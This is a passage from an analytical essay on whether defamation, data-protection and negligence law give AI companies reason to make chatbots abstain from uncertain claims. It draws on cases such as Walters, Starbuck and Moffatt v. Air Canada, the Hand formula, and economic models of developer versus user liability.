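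Three weeks later, Senator Blackburn wrote again. By her account in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Google had replied that all language models hallucinate and that the withdrawal sufficiently reduced the risk. She responded that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent the accusation when asked the same question, so Google must know how to prevent it.

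Her comparison shows that this error was avoidable, but not how Gemini avoided it. Gemini might have searched the web, abstained because its confidence was low, or had more information about her to begin with. Google might also have added a filter after her first letter. The difference matters for Okafor, who would benefit from better abstention but not from a filter on a senator's name.

### Data protection law as another explanation

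OpenAI may have blocked some names in ChatGPT for privacy reasons rather than because of defamation. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to correct inaccurate data about them or erase their data. OpenAI wouldn't discuss individual cases, but its spokesman said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy".

This explanation fits Scorza best. Techdirt says that in 2023 he described how to use the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data. He was on the board of Italy's data protection authority, according to an article that Mind Matters quotes. The authority had briefly banned ChatGPT that year, partly because it gave inaccurate information about people, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to satisfy him.

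Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data after ChatGPT said he was dead. He reported that the company put a filter on his name instead. He considered the filter inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which it apparently did not do.

Data protection is a less natural explanation for Hood, an Australian, and Turley, an American, who had both publicly complained about damage to their reputations. It is still possible, because The Wall Street Journal notes that OpenAI's policy allows anyone to ask it to remove their data. Both explanations can also apply to the same person.

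Data protection law covers many errors that defamation law leaves out. In 2024, the European privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for someone, and asked for a correction. A wrong birthday doesn't harm anyone's reputation, but it is inaccurate personal data, as is a false statement that someone with a conviction has none. Data protection law is therefore more like a test that deducts points for every error, and it gives a company some reason to make its model say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday.

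But requests under this law also concern one person at a time, and a filter is still the easiest response. Binns and Edwards describe two alternatives that change the model itself. A developer can try to make the model "unlearn" the text that mentions a person, or edit a particular fact in it. Unlearning tends to make a model worse at other tasks, and Binns and Edwards estimate that performance would suffer significantly if requests reached the hundreds of thousands. Google received about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years that Europeans could make them. Researchers claim to have edited tens of thousands of facts in a single model, but it is unclear whether editing would work for millions of requests.

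Editing also seems better suited to a wrong birthday that the model always gives than to Okafor's conviction. If the model invents a different court and sum each time, there may be no single false fact to correct, and the model instead needs to say that it doesn't know.

Companies may have a legal argument for leaving the model unchanged. Hamburg's data protection authority has argued that language models don't contain personal data, partly because they break names into fragments such as "Mü" and "ller". If that is right, the duty to correct errors might not apply to the model itself. Binns and Edwards reply that two of OpenAI's models process "Müller" as a single unit, and that a model uses the surrounding words to distinguish one Müller from another. They also note that researchers have located specific facts inside models. They concede that the authority may be right about people with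 no online presence.

Regulators could still demand a general improvement, since they don't have to wait for each victim to sue. So far, a European task force on ChatGPT has hinted at milder measures, such as telling users how the system produces its answers and warning them that the answers may be made up. Such warnings wouldn't give a company much reason to get its model to say "I don't know" when it should.

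### Changes that outsiders would not notice

A user who runs into a name block sees an error message and can post it online. If a company instead trains its model to withhold doubtful accusations, users see an ordinary "I don't know" and have no reason to connect it with a complaint. The public would therefore probably miss training changes made in response to complaints, even if it found every name block.

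The kinds of questions on which models abstain may indicate a company's motive. A company worried mainly about defamation claims would concentrate on accusations against people, while one that wanted a more reliable product would try to reduce errors on all subjects. This evidence is imperfect, because a general method may be the easiest way to reduce false accusations, but it is better than a count of blocks.

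OpenAI's newer models fit the second description better. GPT-5-mini abstains far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA, where few wrong answers could lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini in August 2025, about three months after winning the Walters case, so that case can't have scared the company into releasing a more cautious model.

An earlier release is even harder to attribute to legal pressure. In April 2025, while Walters was still suing it, OpenAI released o3, which hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on the company's own test of facts about people. OpenAI may have expected to win the case or cared more about o3's other abilities, but the lawsuit evidently didn't stop it from releasing a model that made more false statements about people.

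Google also claimed to have fixed errors when Starbuck later sued it. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that a spokesperson said most of his allegations relate to hallucinations by Bard that Google addressed in 2023. The spokesperson doesn't say how Google addressed them, and the false AI statements cited in the lawsuit all date from 2025.

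Even without legal liability, companies have good commercial reasons to reduce hallucination, because users who discover errors may leave. OpenAI's published account of why models hallucinate focuses on training and test scores.

The same work can help a company in court, as it helped OpenAI against Walters, whatever the company's reason for doing it. A company may also avoid putting a legal motive in writing, because a memo about how often its model defames people could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the problem.

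Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck is the clearest documented link between a lawsuit and general work on hallucination. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that he agreed in August 2025 to advise Meta on reducing political bias and the risk of hallucinations. But Starbuck is a filmmaker and activist, and he advises Meta's Product Policy team, which presumably doesn't train its models. The settlement shows that a lawsuit can lead a company to seek advice on hallucination, but it is weak evidence that Meta's models got better at recognizing what they don't know.

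## Whether a duty of care could require models to abstain

Blocking Okafor's name after she complains doesn't protect the next person a chatbot falsely accuses, and the company can't tell in advance who that will be. But a private individual can usually sue over the first false statement if the company was negligent. Negligence law is therefore the best reason to think defamation claims could lead companies to build models that say "I don't know" at the right moments.

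### A precaution for people the company can't name

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant failed to take a precaution that was available at a reasonable cost. Some precautions against hallucination now exist, such as asking a model the same question twice and withholding the answer if the two replies contradict each other. To avoid liability to people it has never heard of, an AI company needs a check that works for statements about anyone, and the obvious candidates are checks on the model's confidence.

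Volokh made a similar argument in 2023. American courts often ask whether a product that injured someone had a "reasonable alternative design", and Volokh thinks they could ask the same about a chatbot that invents accusations. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he describes asking ChatGPT for ten American law professors with criminal convictions. The answer listed two and said the first had faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for details of the allegations, ChatGPT retracted them and apologized. He reasons that if a follow-up question exposes the error, the company could have the model recheck its answer before the user sees it, at least when the answer seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

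One exchange can't show how often a second answer is better than the first, and a model may retract something true. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues is much stronger evidence, because comparing two answers cut the errors of four leading models by a third to two-thirds. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about this precaution, since three of the four researchers have worked there.

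Volokh also points out that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discusses self-harm, hateful content and attack planning but never mentions libel, defamation or reputation. He cites a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a risk could count as evidence that its design was defective. A company that measures how often its model invents accusations would at least avoid the criticism that it failed to consider the risk.

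### The Hand formula applied to a second answer

The best-known test of a reasonable precaution comes from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbor with nobody on board, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that people should take a precaution if

B < P × H,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and H is the size of the harm. If a precaution only reduces the risk, the right side is the expected harm that it prevents. Courts seldom put numbers into the formula, but doing so shows what the argument depends on.

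At the prices Kalai and colleagues paid, generating a second answer and comparing it with the first might cost about 1.6 cents per question. For every 100 questions, this check prevented about 30 of GPT-5's errors and withheld 7 correct answers. If each withheld answer were worth 10 cents to a user, the burden would be $1.60 for the checks plus 70 cents for the withheld answers, or about 8 cents per error prevented.

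Suppose that these errors are false accusations, and that one in 10,000 costs its victim $50,000 in lost work. The expected harm is $5 per false accusation, more than 60 times the burden of preventing it. The check would still be worthwhile if only one false accusation in 600,000 caused that much harm.

The result changes if the company has to check every reply. If only one reply in 1,000 contains an accusation, checking them all costs about $53 for each false accusation prevented, far more than the $5 of harm. A court could still require Volokh's narrower version, which rechecks only replies that seem to accuse someone. That would protect Okafor without giving the company any reason to make its model abstain on birthdays or drug doses. A court would have reason to require checks on every subject only if it also counted the harm from other kinds of error.

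P in this formula is the chance that somebody gets hurt, not the chance that somebody sues. A court could therefore decide that the company should have used the check even though most victims never find out about the accusation. But the company pays only when a victim finds out and wins.

### Why a clear standard could make answering pay

A negligence rule could be a better incentive for abstention than a rule that makes a company pay for every false accusation, because under negligence a careful company owes nothing for the errors that remain.

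In the earlier example with 1,000 accusations, the company earned a cent for each true one, and its model was 95% confident in 600 of its answers. If each false accusation costs the company 50 cents, giving those 600 answers earns $5.70 and costs $15, so the company does better to refuse the whole topic. But suppose a court has held that withholding the other 400 answers is sufficient care. The 30 false accusations that remain then cost the company only legal fees, and it keeps the $5.70. This is true whether a false accusation would otherwise have cost 50 cents or $50. A clear standard would therefore remove the main reason to refuse, which is that even careful answers can be expensive.

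The company would still refuse if the check cost more than $5.70 per 1,000 questions. The estimate above is $16, so the cost would have to fall by about two-thirds. That seems achievable for a developer that runs its own models, but less so for a small business that pays another company for every reply.

This arrangement leaves these victims uncompensated. If one of the 30 remaining accusations is about Okafor, she has suffered the same harm as before but recovers nothing, because the company was careful.

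### Other precautions that might satisfy a court

The case for abstention depends on courts requiring this particular precaution, but Volokh's list includes others. A company could check that any quotation in a reply appears in the training text or, if that isn't feasible, stop its chatbot from using quotation marks outside fiction. Made-up quotations make an accusation more believable, so removing the marks might reduce the harm, but the model would invent just as many accusations.

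Refusing to discuss crimes is also a precaution, and the Hand formula sometimes favors it. In the example, refusing the 600 remaining questions would prevent 30 more false accusations but withhold 570 true ones, a ratio of 1 to 19. If each false accusation has an expected harm of $5, refusal is the better precaution when a true accusation is worth less than about 26 cents to users. A true accusation may well be worth more than that on average, given how much a school board can save by learning of a real conviction. Courts in negligence cases also tend to examine how carefully someone did something, not whether she should have done it at all, so they would probably not require refusal.

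But a company can choose refusal without a court requiring it, and refusal is easier to defend than abstaining claim by claim. A chatbot that declines the question makes no false statement, so there is hardly anything to sue over. A company that abstains claim by claim has to show that its confidence threshold was reasonable and that its confidence estimates were accurate for people like Okafor. That requires testing the model on many accusations against little-known people, each reliably known to be true or false. The company may also have to litigate for years before a judge accepts the evidence.

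The company could also argue, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, that it was already more careful than its competitors, but that isn't necessarily a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard equipment. A future plaintiff could similarly argue that models across the industry guess too much, citing the experiments on consistency checks. *Walters* doesn't show how a court would respond to that evidence, because Walters didn't present any.

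Judges and juries might struggle to assess whether a model should have abstained. As Volokh acknowledges in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), people without technical training may have to decide which designs are feasible, although they already do so in cases about cars, drugs and surgery. A jury can easily understand that a chatbot refused to discuss crimes, but it would be harder to explain why a 90% confidence threshold was reasonable, or why answers given with 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time for people with common names.

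A duty to abstain also faces an objection of principle. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that AI companies, like newspapers, have a general right to choose what to publish or refuse, and that users and competitors can punish bad choices. It accepts that defamation law still applies, but warns against liability that works like censorship in advance. A rule requiring a model to withhold statements below a certain confidence could raise that concern, since some of those statements would be true.

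### Public figures and records of doubt

Because public figures must prove actual malice, a company could skip every available check and still not be liable to them. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to require proof that the company knew of a specific falsehood. The researchers compare this to copyright cases in which a website's general knowledge that users might upload pirated videos did not make it liable.

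Volokh's proposed duty to act on complaints would help public figures such as Starbuck. JOTWELL, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, calls this duty "notice-and-blocking". A company could meet it without making its model abstain.

The actual malice rule might discourage confidence checks. If a company's records show that its model had 40% confidence in an accusation and the company displayed it anyway, a plaintiff could argue that the company had serious doubts. A company that never measured confidence has no such record. Henderson and colleagues raise a similar concern about human feedback, because correcting a model's answers can show that the company knew what sort of harm the model might cause. They also worry that companies will avoid looking into what their models write.

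Courts could reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as they sometimes do when someone strongly suspects a fact and takes steps to avoid confirming it. Henderson and colleagues argue for another remedy, under which trying to remove false statements would never increase a company's liability. They base it on the part of Section 230 that protects online services when they remove objectionable material in good faith.

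Their main proposal is to drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation. A company would instead avoid liability if a court found that it had used standard practices for reducing false statements. Volokh, by contrast, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as The New York Times. That makes it harder to justify dropping the actual malice rule for AI alone.

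A list of protected practices could include abstention, but the examples from Henderson and colleagues don't. Their examples are encouraging human feedback, requiring companies to respond to complaints about persistent errors, and limiting what an AI system can say on sensitive subjects, which is close to refusing whole topics. They did describe declining uncertain questions as a way to reduce false statements, but in 2023 they considered reliable confidence estimates an unsolved research problem. The evidence for confidence checks is better now, so a list written today could reasonably require one. It would need to specify a test, for example that no more than 5% of the accusations a model makes are false, because otherwise a company could install a check that rarely withholds anything.

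### Who should check, the developer or the user

Users can take precautions too. The school board could look up the court records before dismissing Okafor, and a lawyer can look up a case before citing it. If the law makes users responsible for checking what a model tells them, developers may have less reason to prevent errors.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) analyzes this problem with an economic model. An expert, such as a doctor or an architect, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option earns nothing and harms nobody. The risky one earns V, but with probability q it causes a larger harm, H, to someone else and damages the expert's reputation by d.

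An AI system advises the expert. With probability p its information is sound and its advice is right. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay k for a check that exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can pay to raise p above a baseline that outside research provides for free, but customers can't see whether it has.

If the expert is liable for the harm, she makes the best possible decisions about when to check and when to take the risk, because she bears all the consequences. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it doesn't pay for errors and customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see.

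If the developer is liable, it invests until a further increase in p costs as much as the liability it avoids. Per unit of p, that saving is

qH/2 if the expert doesn't check, and (1 − m)qH/2 if she does.

The expert now has less reason to be careful because somebody else pays for the harm. She never checks favorable advice if she cares little about her reputation. If she cares a lot, she may check too much or avoid the risky option even when it is worth taking.

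Better checking by users can lead the developer to invest less in reliability. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. With these values, the developer saves 3 per unit of p if experts don't check and only 0.6 if they do.

With those figures and the cost of investment in the same illustration, the formulas give the following results for a risky activity.

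| Baseline reliability (p) | What a liable expert does with favorable advice | Better party to hold liable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Ignores it | Expert liability gives no benefit |
| 14% to 65% | Checks it | Expert |
| 65% to 89% | Checks it | Developer |
| Above 89% | Follows it without checking | Developer |

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule may change as AI improves, because the expert's checks matter more than the developer's investment while the technology is poor, but less once it is good. If nobody is liable, the developer doesn't invest and only the expert's reputation restrains her.

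Another possible rule would make the expert liable unless she checked the AI's output, in which case the developer would pay. Experts would then check too often, simply to avoid liability. Once the AI was reliable enough that experts stopped checking, the developer would no longer face liability and would stop investing.

These results support the idea that a liable developer will work to reduce hallucinations. They give less support to the idea that it will teach its AI to abstain, because the analysis assumes an AI that always gives advice. The developer's spending produces more sound information but doesn't improve recognition of unsound information. If the AI could say "I don't know" when it was hallucinating, it would give the expert for free some of the warnings she now pays for.

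The model also assumes that whoever is liable fully compensates the victims. Most victims of defamation in private chats never learn of the accusation, so the developer's incentive in those cases would be much weaker than qH/2.

### Errors about refunds, health and companies

A company loses little by refusing questions about crimes, because few customers ask them. It would lose much more if it had to refuse questions on every subject where an error might be expensive. Liability for a wide range of errors might therefore encourage abstention where liability for defamation alone would not.

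The best-known decision about another kind of error is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36. The airline then refused a refund because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

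Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Because Moffatt was a customer, Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

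The Air Canada decision is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place on November 11, 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older type that selects prewritten replies. The tribunal also didn't discuss which precautions Air Canada should have taken. But its reasoning would also apply to a refund policy hallucinated by a language model.

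Refusing to discuss refunds is a poor option for an airline, since answering questions about them is much of the chatbot's job. Suppose that each correct answer saves a $5 phone call and that one wrong answer in ten leads to a $650 claim. A wrong answer then costs $65 on average, 13 times what a correct one saves, so the chatbot should answer when its confidence is above 93% and otherwise pass the customer to an employee. Suppose also that the chatbot is perfectly calibrated, and that out of every 1,000 questions it is 98% confident on 900 and 60% confident on the other 100.

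| Policy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 942 | 58 | $940 |
| Answer only the 900 | 882 | 18 | $3,240 |
| Refuse the topic | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Confidence estimates are worth $2,300 per 1,000 questions to the airline, compared with $3 in the earlier example about accusations. The airline gains more because each correct answer is worth dollars instead of a cent. Its technical problem is also easier, since it knows its own refund policy and can test the chatbot against it.

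A general-purpose chatbot could spread the cost of confidence estimates over many subjects. If the estimates save $3 per 1,000 questions, a company that receives a million questions a month about accusations would need almost 28 years to recover a $1 million investment. If they saved as much per question on another 50 million questions a month about health, money and businesses, the company would recover the investment in less than seven months. That assumes the estimates work equally well on every subject, which may be optimistic, since the selector that Terven and colleagues trained did much worse on a new set of trivia questions.

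It is also unclear how many errors will lead to liability. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because he was its customer and the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. American courts have been reluctant to go much further. Henderson and colleagues describe a case in which the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for presenting a deadly mushroom as edible. Courts have held makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors, but this is a rare exception. A chatbot's advice about mushrooms, or the tenancy advice over which Elmfelt is suing OpenAI, might be closer to the encyclopedia than to an airline's description of its own refunds.

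Later cases offer little evidence. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a trade-press article, claims that courts now hold companies liable for their chatbots' hallucinations, but *Moffatt* is the only ruling it names. Its other main example never reached a court. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device, and a founder publicly corrected it. The article also reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London began offering insurance against losses from AI errors, so some businesses apparently take the risk seriously.

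Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that existing duties to tell the truth in Europe are limited and mostly apply to particular sectors or professions. They propose a general duty for the companies that provide language models. This duty would cover far more than defamation, including the small inaccuracies and oversimplifications that they consider a greater danger than obvious hallucinations. But they emphasize drawing on varied and representative sources, which a company could do without making its model abstain more often.

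Even where liability is broad, it may fall on the business that uses a model instead of the developer that trained it. Air Canada, for example, paid Moffatt. An airline that buys a model can add its own filter but usually can't retrain the model. But the analysis by De Chiara and colleagues suggests that if customers can observe a model's reliability, making them liable leads the developer to invest the right amount, because customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer costly errors. Public tests that deduct points for wrong answers could give customers some information about reliability.

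Even under broad liability, a company could still refuse to answer questions on one small subject. Its chatbot could give careful answers about refunds and medicines but decline every question about criminal records, at almost no cost to the business. The company would have less reason to refuse if it had already paid for confidence estimates that also worked for accusations, because answering Okafor's school board only when the estimated confidence was high would then cost little extra.
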